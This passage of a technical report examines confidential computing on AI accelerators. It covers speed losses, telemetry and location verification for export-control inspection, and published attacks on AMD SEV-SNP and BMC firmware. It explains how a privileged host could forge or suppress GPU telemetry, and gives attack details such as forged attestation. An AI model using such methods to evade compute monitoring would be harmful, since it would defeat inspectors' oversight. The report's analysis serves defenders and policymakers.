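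This separation mainly protects the cloud company from its tenants and from intruders on the host. It doesn't protect tenants from the company, which controls the DPU. It also makes the DPU a valuable target. Eclypsium, for example, used its control of a DPU to alter a model in the host's memory.

### Why confidential mode blocks direct transfers

On an ordinary AI server, the network card reads data straight from GPU memory and sends it to another server, whose card writes it straight into a GPU's memory. NVIDIA calls this GPUDirect RDMA. In confidential mode, the GPU's firewall blocks the network card and every other outside device. The card also lacks the key to decrypt data that the GPU encrypts for the CPU.

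Asad and Grunseid report that turning on confidential mode blocked GPUDirect RDMA on their B200 system. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes also list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential mode on Hopper, including its multi-GPU mode. The notes list it separately from features that "might be enabled in a future release".

The data has to pass through both servers' CPUs. The sending GPU transfers it to the VM through the staging buffer. The VM then copies it, preferably after encrypting it again, to a shared buffer that the network card can read. The receiving server performs the same steps in reverse. The path between CPU and GPU runs at about 10 gigabytes per second, a tenth of the speed of an 800-gigabit card.

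Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this adds, and later measurements are hard to find, but their copy speeds allow a rough estimate for training. Suppose two servers each train a copy of their 41-billion-parameter model, split across eight GPUs. With 16-bit gradients, each GPU would send about 10 GB to its counterpart at every step. That would take a tenth of a second at 100 gigabytes per second but at least a second through the CPUs. If none of it overlapped with computation, going through the CPUs would lengthen a 14-second step by roughly 7 percent, on top of the overhead within each server. With many servers, each GPU would send almost twice as much.

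Inference could slow down more if prefill and decode run on separate servers, which some operators do so that long prompts don't hold up other users' answers. Each key-value cache then has to move from one server to the other. A 10 GB cache would take at least a second to arrive instead of a tenth of a second, and the user would wait for the whole transfer unless the software sent the cache in pieces during prefill. Asad and Grunseid say only that this arrangement is harder to build in confidential mode. An operator can avoid the problem by running both phases on the same server, if the model fits.

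Even if TDISP restores direct transfers, it will protect the data only inside each server, so the cards will still need to encrypt traffic between servers. Ultra Ethernet's designers intend their security layer to work alongside TDISP, and the Intel developers recommended PSP for the same role.

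## Device telemetry and management traffic

An AI server also produces a small, steady flow of telemetry, or readings about the condition of its parts. A GPU's telemetry includes its power draw, temperature, utilization, memory errors and firmware version. Operators use these readings to find failing parts and stay within their power budget. Tenants can use them to check that a rented GPU is running at full speed.

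Outside inspectors are starting to rely on telemetry too. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require its telemetry service, Fleet Intelligence, at "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the US. The service is meant to let these companies prove the identity and location of their chips in US export-control audits. An operator that collects telemetry for its own use has little reason to falsify it and mainly needs protection against intruders, but an inspector also has to allow for a dishonest operator.

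### From the sensor to the dashboard

NVIDIA's *Architecture*, part of the service's documentation, describes how a reading gets from the GPU to NVIDIA's cloud. The GPU passes it to the driver, where the NVML software library retrieves it. The DCGM monitoring program then collects it from NVML, and an agent on the host sends it to the cloud.

After telemetry leaves the GPU, every step that handles it runs on the host's CPU. An administrator, or an intruder with the same rights, could modify the driver, substitute a library that returns made-up numbers, or alter the agent, whose source code is public. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log.

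Hiding data is even easier than falsifying it. NVIDIA's *Configuration* lists settings that leave the metrics out of each export or turn off attestation. An inspector would notice the missing data but might miss a plausible false number.

### A signed utilization record

To authenticate a reading, the GPU has to sign it with a private key that never leaves the chip. As in attestation, the signature must also cover a fresh nonce or a counter to prevent replay. In outline:

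record = *m*, Sign(*k*, *m*), where *m* = (device, counter, nonce, time, firmware hash, readings)

Here *k* is the GPU's private key. No current GPU is known to produce the following record, but it shows what one might contain:

| Field | Example | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Fingerprint of the GPU's public key | 32 |
| Counter | 88,213 | 8 |
| Nonce | Random number from the inspector | 32 |
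| Time | 14:06:00 | 8 |
| Firmware hash | Hash of the running firmware | 48 |
| Sixteen readings | Utilization 97%, power 940 W, temperature 71°C, and so on | 64 |
| Signature | Elliptic-curve signature | 96 |
| Total | | 288 |

The inspector checks the signature, the nonce and the firmware hash, and confirms that the previous record was number 88,212. A gap in the numbers would show that the host had dropped a record. The counter has to survive restarts, or the host could reset it by rebooting the GPU.

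If 10,000 GPUs each sent one record a minute, the daily volume would be:

10,000 × 1,440 × 288 bytes ≈ 4.1 GB

That averages about 0.4 megabits per second for the whole fleet. With the largest quantum-resistant ML-DSA signatures, the traffic would be 69 GB a day, or 6.4 megabits per second, which is less than a thousandth of a percent of what one 800-gigabit network card can carry. The inspector would need to check 167 signatures per second, which one CPU core could handle. Signed telemetry would therefore have almost no effect on speed.

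A valid signature proves which device produced a reading but not that the reading is accurate. Some owners of gaming cards solder an extra resistor across the card's current-sensing resistor, which makes the card underreport its power draw. A GPU that signs its telemetry would sign the false reading if it were modified the same way.

NVIDIA's basic utilization figure can be accurate but misleading. It measures the share of time in which at least one kernel was running, so a trivial program in an endless loop can push it to 100 percent. Asad and Grunseid found that earlier programs could leave a GPU in a state where it showed 100 percent utilization while running more slowly than normal. In one early run, this made a 2 percent overhead look like 16 percent.

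### What Fleet Intelligence signs

NVIDIA first presented Fleet Intelligence as an optional service and said that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The service opened for general use in May 2026, free of charge. It handles different kinds of data in different ways:

| Data | Default interval | Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and configuration measurements | 24 hours | Signature from the GPU |
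| Power, temperature, utilization and errors | 1 minute | Login token stored on the host |
| Hardware and software inventory | 1 hour | Login token stored on the host |
| Location group, or "compute zone" | Entered by the operator | None beyond the operator's word |

The GPU's signature therefore covers much the same information as an ordinary attestation report. NVIDIA does not describe a device signature on the minute-by-minute readings. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the agent receives its token when the operator enrolls the machine and then uses it for every export. The token shows that the sender had the machine's credentials, but a program on the host could use the same token to send invented readings.

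NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes separate tabs for telemetry and for the integrity check, so an inspector can't assume that a passed integrity check covers the telemetry graphs. The service supports attestation only on Blackwell and Rubin, so its data from Hopper GPUs carries no device signature, although Hopper can produce signed reports.

Accelerators from other companies that sign routine telemetry are hard to find. Tenants in a confidential VM may have more reason to trust the readings than inspectors do, because the driver's exchanges with the GPU are encrypted and authenticated. If the readings travel over that channel, the host can't alter them in transit. But they carry no digital signature, so the tenant can't prove to anyone else that they are genuine.

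NVIDIA says the agent should take up less than 1 percent of CPU time and less than 500 MB of memory.

### The BMC and Redfish

Operators can also read many of the same sensors through the BMC, the small computer for remote management. It communicates with the GPUs over separate wires on the circuit board and keeps working when the operating system crashes. Comparing its readings with the host's could expose tampering on the host, unless the attacker also controls the BMC.

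Many BMCs still support IPMI, a protocol from 1998 with a serious login weakness: anyone who supplies a valid username can obtain a value computed from that user's password, then guess passwords offline until one matches. Redfish, the modern replacement, sends commands and readings over HTTPS, which stops eavesdroppers on the management network if the operator's software checks the BMC's certificate. However, BMCs often come with self-signed certificates, which give the software no independent way to confirm that it is connected to the right machine.

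HTTPS protection also ends at the BMC, so a hijacked BMC can send false temperatures over a properly encrypted connection. Redfish has a command for requesting a component's signed SPDM measurements, which the BMC can pass on but not alter. Those measurements normally cover firmware and configuration, not power or utilization.

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC firmware, which many server makers use. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, received the maximum severity score of 10. MegaRAC's Redfish service trusted requests from the BMC's own host, but it identified them partly by a header that a remote attacker could forge. The attacker could then create an administrator account without a password. HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight H100s, is one of the affected servers. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to its list of vulnerabilities that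 attackers are known to exploit, the first BMC flaw on that list.

Two flaws in Supermicro's BMCs, which the security firm Binarly disclosed in September 2025, let an attacker make such access permanent. Someone with administrator rights on the BMC could install malicious firmware that passed the signature check. The check hashed the regions listed in a table inside the firmware image. An attacker could move the genuine code elsewhere in the image, point the table at it, and put malicious code in its old place. NVIDIA's researchers had reported an earlier version of the problem, and Binarly found a way around Supermicro's fix.

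Encrypting Redfish traffic barely affects speed. These flaws were in how the firmware checked requests and updates, so stronger encryption would not have prevented them.

### Diagnostic detail lost in confidential mode

Detailed telemetry can leak secrets. A kernel's duration depends on the size of the matrices it multiplies, so precise timings could help someone work out a model's structure or the length of a prompt. NVIDIA therefore restricts timing and profiling in confidential mode.

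Asad and Grunseid report that CUDA's event timer, normally used to time GPU work, can return negative durations in this mode. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, still runs, but without GPU tracing. Developers can still measure total running time, trace system calls on the CPU, or read a clock register from code on the GPU. Coarse readings such as power and overall utilization also remain available.

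Asad and Grunseid had to turn on the GPU's debug mode to time individual launches. This slowed the workload, so they excluded those runs from their throughput results. Debug mode is unsuitable for a service with customers because it weakens the GPU's protections, and a careful tenant would reject an attestation report that showed it was on.

An operator can see that a confidential server is slow but may not be able to find out which kernel is responsible. Operators usually reproduce the problem on an ordinary server with harmless data, but that doesn't help when confidential mode itself causes the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid therefore used system calls traced on the CPU to attribute the added launch time to the encrypted command channel.

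### Verifying where a chip is

GPS signals rarely penetrate a data center and are easy to fake, so the leading proposals for locating chips time a signal instead. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how this works. A "landmark" server at a known location sends a challenge to the GPU, which returns a reply that proves its identity. The server measures the round-trip time *t*. Since nothing travels faster than light, at speed *c*:

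distance ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

This comes to 150 kilometers per millisecond. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur received a reply within 10 milliseconds, the GPU would have to be within 1,500 kilometers, too close to be in mainland China. The host can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so it could make a distant chip seem close only by extracting the chip's key and signing from a machine near the landmark.

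A late reply proves much less about where the GPU is, because a busy network or a slow signature can delay a reply just as distance does. Each millisecond that the GPU spends signing adds 150 kilometers to the upper limit on its distance. A smuggled chip kept offline doesn't reply at all, so someone has to investigate missing replies as well.

Transformer reports that a demonstration on H100s used Google Cloud servers as landmarks. It also cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* calls the approach feasible and relatively cheap, and recommends combining it with a central chip registry.

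CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by a policy center at Georgetown University, also favors timed signals but is more cautious, warning that their "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. It recommends physical inspections to follow up leads, a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, and a trusted third party to run the landmarks. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote it, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios. In those simulations, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did.

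The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays a claim by Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, that NVIDIA's representatives said privately that tracking was feasible, though he has nothing in writing. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his claim more believable. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the wider overhaul as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

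It is less clear how well Fleet Intelligence can establish a location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* says the service combines telemetry with communication delays, but NVIDIA's technical documentation describes only the location group the operator enters. If the service times replies from the host's agent rather than replies signed with the GPU's key, it locates the server running the agent, which may not contain the GPU.

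### Verifying what a chip is doing

An inspector might also want to know whether a data center is training a large model. Attestation could show which training software a confidential VM had started, but Ansari considers it suited only to limited checks on single GPUs until confidential computing works reliably across whole clusters. Rubin's encrypted racks bring that closer, though a frontier training run spans many racks.

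Monfared and colleagues try to do without trusted hardware. In one of their tests, an inspector sends the GPU a random value, and the GPU uses it to generate two large matrices and then multiplies them. The inspector checks the answer and measures how long the GPU took. If the average time over many rounds exceeds a set limit, the GPU may be busy with something else or may not be the promised model. Other tests measure how fast the GPU performs calculations that it can't do in parallel, and check whether data is really in its own memory.

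The researchers present these tests as rough indicators, not cryptographic proof. A slow answer shows that something else is using the GPU but doesn't distinguish forbidden training from a busy chatbot. Unlike a signed record, the tests also use computing time and power that the operator could otherwise sell.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured a GPU's supply current with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a wire and measures its current, rather than with the GPU's own sensors. The recordings covered 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. Kimpson fitted a model only to the permitted work, idling and inference, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

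The method depends on recordings that cover all the permitted work and nothing else. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97 percent of declared idle time, an obvious error. A recording that contained hidden training could be more dangerous, because the monitor might learn to treat that training as normal. An inspector would therefore need to supervise the initial recordings and keep the owner from tampering with the coil afterward.

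## Total speed loss and why operators leave protections off

The total speed loss from slow launches, blocked copies and encrypted links varies by service, so an operator has to measure the whole workload. Published losses range from zero to more than half of a server's throughput.

Two studies of Hopper GPUs provide a comparison with the Blackwell tests. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compares single-H100 machines rented on Google Cloud with and without protections. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tests an H100 and an H200, the newest confidential GPUs at the time.

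The studies count the loss in different ways. Verma and Drean mostly report added time per token. If each token takes a fraction *r* longer, then:

throughput lost = *r* / (1 + *r*)

Their worst case, 118 percent more time per token, is therefore a 54 percent loss of throughput. Wang and colleagues divide the gap by the confidential server's throughput instead of the ordinary server's, which turns a 15.0 percent loss into 17.7 percent. The table gives every loss as a share of the ordinary server's throughput:

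| Source and interest | Hardware and model | Software | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs | B300 server, Qwen3.5-397B | SGLang, patched | 4–256 requests | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, at a confidential-computing vendor | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B | SGLang, patched | 1–32 requests | Under 1% |
| The same | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | SGLang, patched | 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | 2.8–3.6% |
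| The same | One B200, Qwen3-8B | SGLang, unpatched | 16–64 requests | 34–39% |
| Verma and Drean, at a seller of confidential inference | B300, best case | Software adapted by NVIDIA | Varied | About 1% |
| The same | One B300, Gemma 4 31B | vLLM, unpatched | 8 requests | 11–22% |
| The same | Eight B300s, Kimi K2.6 | vLLM, unpatched | 1–32 requests | 33–54% |
| Yin and Wang, at the vendor Phala | B300, Qwen3.6-27B | vLLM, unpatched | 128 requests | 21–26% |
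| Wang and colleagues, at Anonym, a Mozilla company | One H100, Mistral-7B | Not stated | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| The same | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not stated | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, mostly at Phala, with a grant from the GPU-rental firm io.net | One H100 or H200, models of 8 to 70 billion parameters | vLLM 0.5.4 | One request at a time, or full load | 0–8.8% |

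Anonym, an advertising technology company, has the least obvious stake in how large the speed loss is. The other results come from companies with something to sell, but those companies do not always report smaller losses. Tinfoil and Confidential.ai, which both sell confidential computing, report the highest losses. A vendor can also use a large loss on unpatched software to show its skill in removing that loss.

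### Why the results disagree

Software explains the widest gaps. Verma and Drean ran the same model, Gemma 4 31B, on three serving programs and found that unmodified vLLM was far slower in confidential mode than the two programs NVIDIA had adapted. Asad and Grunseid's results for SGLang with and without patches differ by more than 30 percentage points, but the patched and unpatched tests also used different models.

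Serving more requests at once tends to reduce the speed loss on unpatched vLLM, because each step takes longer and the fixed delays make up a smaller share of it. On patched software, more requests can increase the loss. With Kimi K2.6 on unpatched vLLM, the added time per token fell from 118 percent with one short request to 99 percent with four. With long prompts, it fell from 69 percent with 16 requests to 49 percent with 32.

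Patches remove most of those fixed delays. On patched SGLang with eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured no loss with 1 or 8 requests, 3.4 percent with 16, and 5.4 percent with 64 or 128. They attribute the rise to heavier encrypted traffic between the GPUs. The loss NVIDIA reported for 1,024-token prompts also rose, from 2.0 percent with 4 requests to 7.5 percent with 128, before falling to 4.6 percent with 256. A test with a single request could therefore show the largest loss on one program and the smallest on another.

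Longer requests usually reduce the loss. On one B300 with unpatched vLLM, Gemma 4 31B lost 22 percent with 128-token prompts and answers, and 11 percent with 8,192-token prompts and 512-token answers. On patched SGLang, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 7.4 percent with 512-token prompts and answers, and 4.3 percent when both had 2,048 tokens.

The overhead also depends on the GPU generation and the number of GPUs, since splitting a model across more GPUs adds exchanges between them. For a fully loaded server running unadapted software, Verma and Drean suggest planning for an overhead of about 14 percent on Hopper and 25 to 30 percent on Blackwell.

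Large models generally lose less speed than small ones. On a single H200, Verma and Drean measured a loss of 8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 1 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Wang and colleagues found a larger loss for Qwen3-30B-A3B than for Mistral-7B, but the Qwen model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The amount of computation in each step probably matters more than the number of parameters in memory.

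The low losses measured in 2024 don't reliably predict the losses with current software. vLLM 0.5.4 did little to prepare one step while the GPU worked on another, so confidential mode probably had less overlap to disrupt. The 70-billion-parameter model showed almost no loss for a different reason. Its server was so slow that almost any delay added by confidential mode would have been hard to detect. Zhu and colleagues compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each, or about 35 GB in total, which the H100 could read from memory in 9 milliseconds, yet each token took about 400 milliseconds.

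### Rules of a fair test

A fair test of speed loss changes only the protections. Asad and Grunseid ran both modes on the same server, GPUs and disks, and changed only the GPU's confidential mode and the VM's protection. Wang and colleagues compared cloud machines of the same type, but these may have run on different physical servers.

Each run also needs to start without GPU state left over from earlier runs. Leftover state made a 2 percent loss look like 16 percent in Asad and Grunseid's tests, so they rebooted the server for every result they reported.

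Measuring small differences in speed requires repeated runs. Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7 twice with 32 requests and 1,024-token prompts and answers, and got speed losses of 5.2 and 7.0 percent. Outside their main test, most of their figures come from single runs, as do most of Verma and Drean's.

Both servers should run with their best settings, which may differ. Software in confidential mode can run slower than necessary if it chooses its GPU functions with the unreliable event timer. NVIDIA may have held back the ordinary server by leaving out an option that speeds up communication between GPUs.

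The best settings can differ between ordinary and confidential mode, as they may with speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together. This saves time but adds exchanges between CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that turning it on raised the overhead of confidential mode on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26 percent to about 70 percent. If those figures are added time per token, speculation has to make an ordinary server at least 35 to 40 percent faster to save any time in confidential mode. An operator should compare the fastest setup in each mode, even if only one of them uses speculation.

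Asad and Grunseid, like NVIDIA, compared protected virtual machines with ordinary ones, so their figures leave out any slowdown from moving a service off bare metal, where software runs directly on the server.

Delays measured on an overloaded server can be misleading. Wang and colleagues report that confidential mode increased Mistral-7B's time to first token by 22 percent. They sent the server 10 requests per second, but in their other test it completed only about 1.5 per second with protections off. Even without protections, the queue would have made users wait an average of 280 seconds for a first token. The wait in such a queue depends mostly on throughput, so the 22 percent increase is largely the throughput loss measured again.

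A reasonable load can push the confidential server to its limit before the ordinary one. With 32 simultaneous requests, the confidential server had already reached its limit, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's median time to first token was 20.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds on the ordinary server. With 40 or 50 requests, both servers were near their limits and the difference was under 10 percent.

### From lost speed to extra GPUs

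An operator who wants to serve the same traffic in confidential mode has to make up the lost throughput with more hardware. If a service needs N GPUs with protections off and loses a fraction L of its throughput, then:

GPUs needed = N / (1 − L)

| Throughput lost | Example | Extra GPUs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | One B300 or B200, best patched results | 10 |
| 3% | MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, patched | 31 |
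| 7.5% | NVIDIA's highest loss | 81 |
| 15% | Mistral-7B on an H100 | 176 |
| 35% | Qwen3-8B on unpatched SGLang | 538 |
| 54% | One request at a time on unpatched vLLM | 1,174 |

The extra hardware needed to make up for a speed loss grows faster than the loss itself, because the added GPUs are slowed too. Wang and colleagues divide the speed gap by the protected speed, which is unusual, so their figures of 17.7 percent for Mistral-7B and 21.1 percent for Qwen3 are also the extra hardware needed. They suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent more capacity as a first estimate for similar H100 servers.

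Measurement errors are expensive at this scale. An operator who trusted Asad and Grunseid's false reading of a 16 percent loss would add 190 GPUs per 1,000 to compensate, when the true loss of 2 percent requires only 20. Patching would pay for a lot of engineering, since cutting a loss from 35 to 3 percent saves about 500 GPUs per 1,000.

Electricity use rises less than the number of GPUs, because a GPU draws less power while it waits. Asad and Grunseid's conclusion that confidential mode doesn't increase energy use holds only for power per GPU. With 64 requests on unpatched SGLang, each B200 drew 21 percent less power but produced 39 percent fewer tokens, so each token took about 29 percent more energy. In their test of Nemotron-3-Super-120B, where the speed loss was under 2 percent at the same load, energy per token hardly changed.

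The formula assumes that the original GPUs were fully busy, so an operator with idle capacity may not need to buy more. Adding GPUs also can't fully fix slow responses, because a lone user whose tokens take twice as long to arrive gains nothing from a second server.

### Off by default, and slow at first

Confidential mode is off until someone turns it on. A Google Cloud customer who wants a confidential H100 has to choose a particular machine type. Other protections are also optional, such as the memory barrier that some BIOS settings leave off and the encryption in Ultra Ethernet. Even Wang and colleagues ran their confidential server with Secure Boot disabled.

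An operator who runs one quick test of confidential mode on unpatched software could reasonably conclude that it is too slow to use. NVIDIA advertises the mode under the heading "No Code Changes", and many programs do run unmodified, but they may run slowly. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the fix for the blocked token copy was not yet standard in serving programs. They cite developers of similar fixes who saw penalties of 40 to 87 percent on other models under heavy load.

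### Lost features and extra work

Some software stops working with the protections on. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 list dozens of incompatible functions, though later versions may have restored some. Programs could not pin memory they had already allocated, share GPU data with graphics software, or use Multi-Process Service, which helps several programs share a GPU. NVIDIA expected eleven of its own sample programs to fail.

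Upgrades also became less flexible. NVIDIA normally lets operators combine certain versions of CUDA with older drivers, but the August 2025 release did not support this in confidential mode. Updating one could therefore force an operator to update the other on every machine.

Long-running jobs could also crash in Hopper's multi-GPU mode. The cipher needs a new starting value for each transfer, and each key allows only a limited number of them. When they run out, transfers fail. Replacing the key would solve the problem, but that mode could not replace keys during a session, so the operator had to restart the VM.

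Confidential mode also blocks direct transfers between GPUs and network cards and removes detailed profiling. For a large training cluster, these losses may matter more than a slowdown of a few percent.

Setting up a confidential server requires matching versions of the GPU's start-up firmware, the host's kernel, the guest operating system and the attestation software. For Intel servers, the 2025 notes required a vendor-modified Linux 6.12 kernel. The kernel requirement seems to have become easier to meet, since NVIDIA's 2026 test used an ordinary Ubuntu 25.10 kernel. The operator still has to decide what counts as a good attestation report and what to do when a server fails the check.

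### Bare-metal clusters

Until recently, confidential mode required a virtual machine, but many operators of large clusters prefer bare metal. Lambda, which rents out GPU servers, says teams at the frontier want bare metal for "uncompromised performance and security". Moving an existing cluster into virtual machines would change how its operator installs software, assigns jobs and finds faults.

On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which removes this requirement. According to *英伟达扩展机密计算服务* (Jiemian News, 2026), it lets developers of frontier models run sensitive work on a cloud company's dedicated servers while managing their own software. In the same announcement, NVIDIA extended its confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and to eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 processors. Google Cloud is adding support to its A4X Max machines, which use GB300 racks,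 and the AI company Cohere plans to use the bare-metal version in its service.

NVIDIA says the model's owner operates and verifies the environment, while the infrastructure provider is outside the trust boundary. This suits a lab that rents whole servers but does not want the provider to see its model weights. Speed measurements are hard to find so soon after the launch, and results from virtual machines may not apply.

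### Chips without a confidential mode

An operator can turn on only the protections its chips support, and the largest AI developers use several kinds of chip. The blogger elsiejang1 reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. OpenAI has arranged to add chips from AMD and Broadcom. If a developer puts the same weights on all its chips, a thief can steal them from the least protected kind, even if confidential mode protects the copies on the NVIDIA GPUs.

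| Company | Confidential mode on its accelerators | Related protections |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, in virtual machines or containers, and now on some bare-metal servers | Signed firmware and attestation |
| Google | TPU 8tx, announced in November 2026 | Also rents out confidential NVIDIA machines |
| AMD | None confirmed | Processors with confidential VMs, and TDISP support in development |
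| AWS | None confirmed for Trainium or Inferentia | Nitro cards that encrypt traffic between servers |
| Huawei | Ascend-CC, a 2024 research prototype | Checks commands without trusting the CPU |

AMD and AWS may offer protections despite the label "none confirmed." VentureBeat contrasts NVIDIA, which builds confidential computing into every component, with AMD, which emphasizes open standards in its Helios rack, but this contrast doesn't establish what Helios's accelerators can protect.

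Google's entry shows how quickly such a table goes out of date. In April 2026, elsiejang1 wrote that TPUs had no support for confidential computing. Google Cloud's recap *What’s new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026) describes the TPU 8tx as offering "hardware-level confidential inference and fine-tuning for regulated industries". The TPU 8tx combines Google's existing TPU 8t chip with AMD processors. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google chose AMD over its own processor because Google's audited confidential software runs only on x86. Accelerator makers therefore need a suitable CPU as well as a suitable accelerator, which may slow the spread of these features.

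### Operators who trust their own site

A company that runs its own models in its own building is both tenant and host, so it may see little reason to give up even 3 percent of its throughput. It can instead spend money on guards, background checks and network monitoring.

That reasoning holds for the threat of a dishonest cloud company but is weaker for an intruder or a corrupt employee. Someone who gains administrator rights on an ordinary server can read the weights from its memory, no matter who owns the building. Confidential mode would make this harder if the same administrator could not also approve the software inside the confidential VM or release the decryption keys. To get much benefit, a company would have to divide those powers among different people, which adds organizational work that benchmarks don't measure.

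Most of the publicly known adopters fit this pattern because their deployments involve two parties that don't fully trust each other. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere added confidential computing so that neither it nor the cloud provider could see customers' data. Apple plans to use NVIDIA's confidential GPUs in Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests from its devices. NVIDIA says Google offers Gemini 3.0 in preview on Dell servers at customers' own sites, and SpaceXAI plans a similar arrangement. In both cases, the model's owner needs to protect its weights from the customer who owns the machine.

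### How often the protections are on

The most widely cited adoption figures come from a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that promotes the technology. VentureBeat reports that 75 percent of organizations said they were adopting confidential computing, but only 18 percent had it in production, while 57 percent were running pilots. Attestation was difficult for 84 percent of respondents, and 75 percent reported a skills shortage.

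The 18 percent figure is weak evidence of how widely confidential computing is used on AI accelerators. It covers confidential computing in general, including on ordinary processors, and it counts organizations rather than machines. A bank with one confidential database and 10,000 unprotected GPUs would count as having it in production. The sponsor also has an interest in showing that adoption is growing, and organizations already interested in confidential computing may have been more willing to answer.

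There is even less evidence that operators deliberately reject the protections. Asad and Grunseid write that most operators would choose economics if confidentiality halved throughput, but they offer no data. Kerravala (2026) writes in *Nvidia built the AI factory* that few companies in the AI boom have put security first, but this is an analyst's impression. These sources and the survey don't give a measured share of GPUs that run with confidential mode off, and they don't distinguish operators who turned it off from those who never turned it on.

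NVIDIA may be able to calculate part of that number from the signed configuration measurements that Fleet Intelligence collects. A published count would still leave out Hopper GPUs, other companies' chips and operators that had not enrolled.

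## How well the protections have held up under attack and review

Confidential mode trades speed for protection that depends on two barriers, one in the CPU and one in the GPU. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the CPU's barrier, both remotely and with cheap hardware attached to the server. Published attacks on the GPU's barrier are much rarer, partly because few outsiders can examine it. Breaking the CPU's barrier also threatens the GPU, because whoever controls the confidential VM controls the GPU.

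### A hostile host without physical access

No published attack appears to let a remote host read prompts or weights out of an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. IBM researchers found that the host can see the size and timing of driver commands, but not their contents. Relay and diversion attacks on attested TLS send a client's data to the wrong machine without breaking into the GPU the client meant to use. Eclypsium was able to alter a model in memory only when certain protections were off.

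This record would be more reassuring if more people had tried to break the protections. Most of the GPU's firmware is secret, so Gu and colleagues could examine little beyond the driver. Intel's TDX has had closer scrutiny. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that Google carried out with Intel over two quarters of 2025, after an earlier review by Google. A comparable public review of NVIDIA's GPU firmware is hard to find.

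AMD's SEV-SNP has suffered the most serious remote attacks. SEV-SNP depends on a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. A security co-processor fills in the table when the server starts. An attack called Fabricked interfered with how memory traffic was routed during start-up. Tom's Hardware reports that it gave a malicious host full read and write access to a VM's memory, succeeded every time, and needed no code inside the VM.

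AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10. The scoring system gives lower scores to attacks that require administrator rights. That makes sense for an ordinary server but is misleading here, because confidential computing is meant to keep the administrator out.

Some of the same researchers then found another way to corrupt the table. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), their Mior attack sends the co-processor's writes to a graphics card instead of main memory. The card returns the expected values when the co-processor checks its writes, so start-up finishes without errors while part of the real table stays blank. The host can then turn on debugging for a VM that forbids it and read or change the VM's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts.

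Mior can also forge attestation. The researchers copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, whose signed reports then described the harmless software. A key broker that accepted such a report would release a model's decryption key to the attacker.

The attacker needs a PCIe device, such as a graphics card, and control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, both of which AMD's threat model assumes may be hostile. The researchers tested only one processor, an EPYC 9135, but consider two earlier generations potentially affected. AMD lists corrected firmware dated August 12, 2026, and planned to send server makers the platform update in December, so many servers probably still lack it.

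A tenant can probably protect itself from Mior by rejecting reports that list old firmware, because the attack changes the VM's measurement but not the firmware version. That defense fails against the attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), which uses only software to extract a root secret from AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. AMD derives the key that signs attestation reports from this secret and the firmware version. Anyone with the secret could therefore sign a report listing any version, so updating the chip would not make its reports trustworthy again.

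AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a related weakness, in which the host makes the co-processor read out-of-date data so that a VM loses its latest changes.

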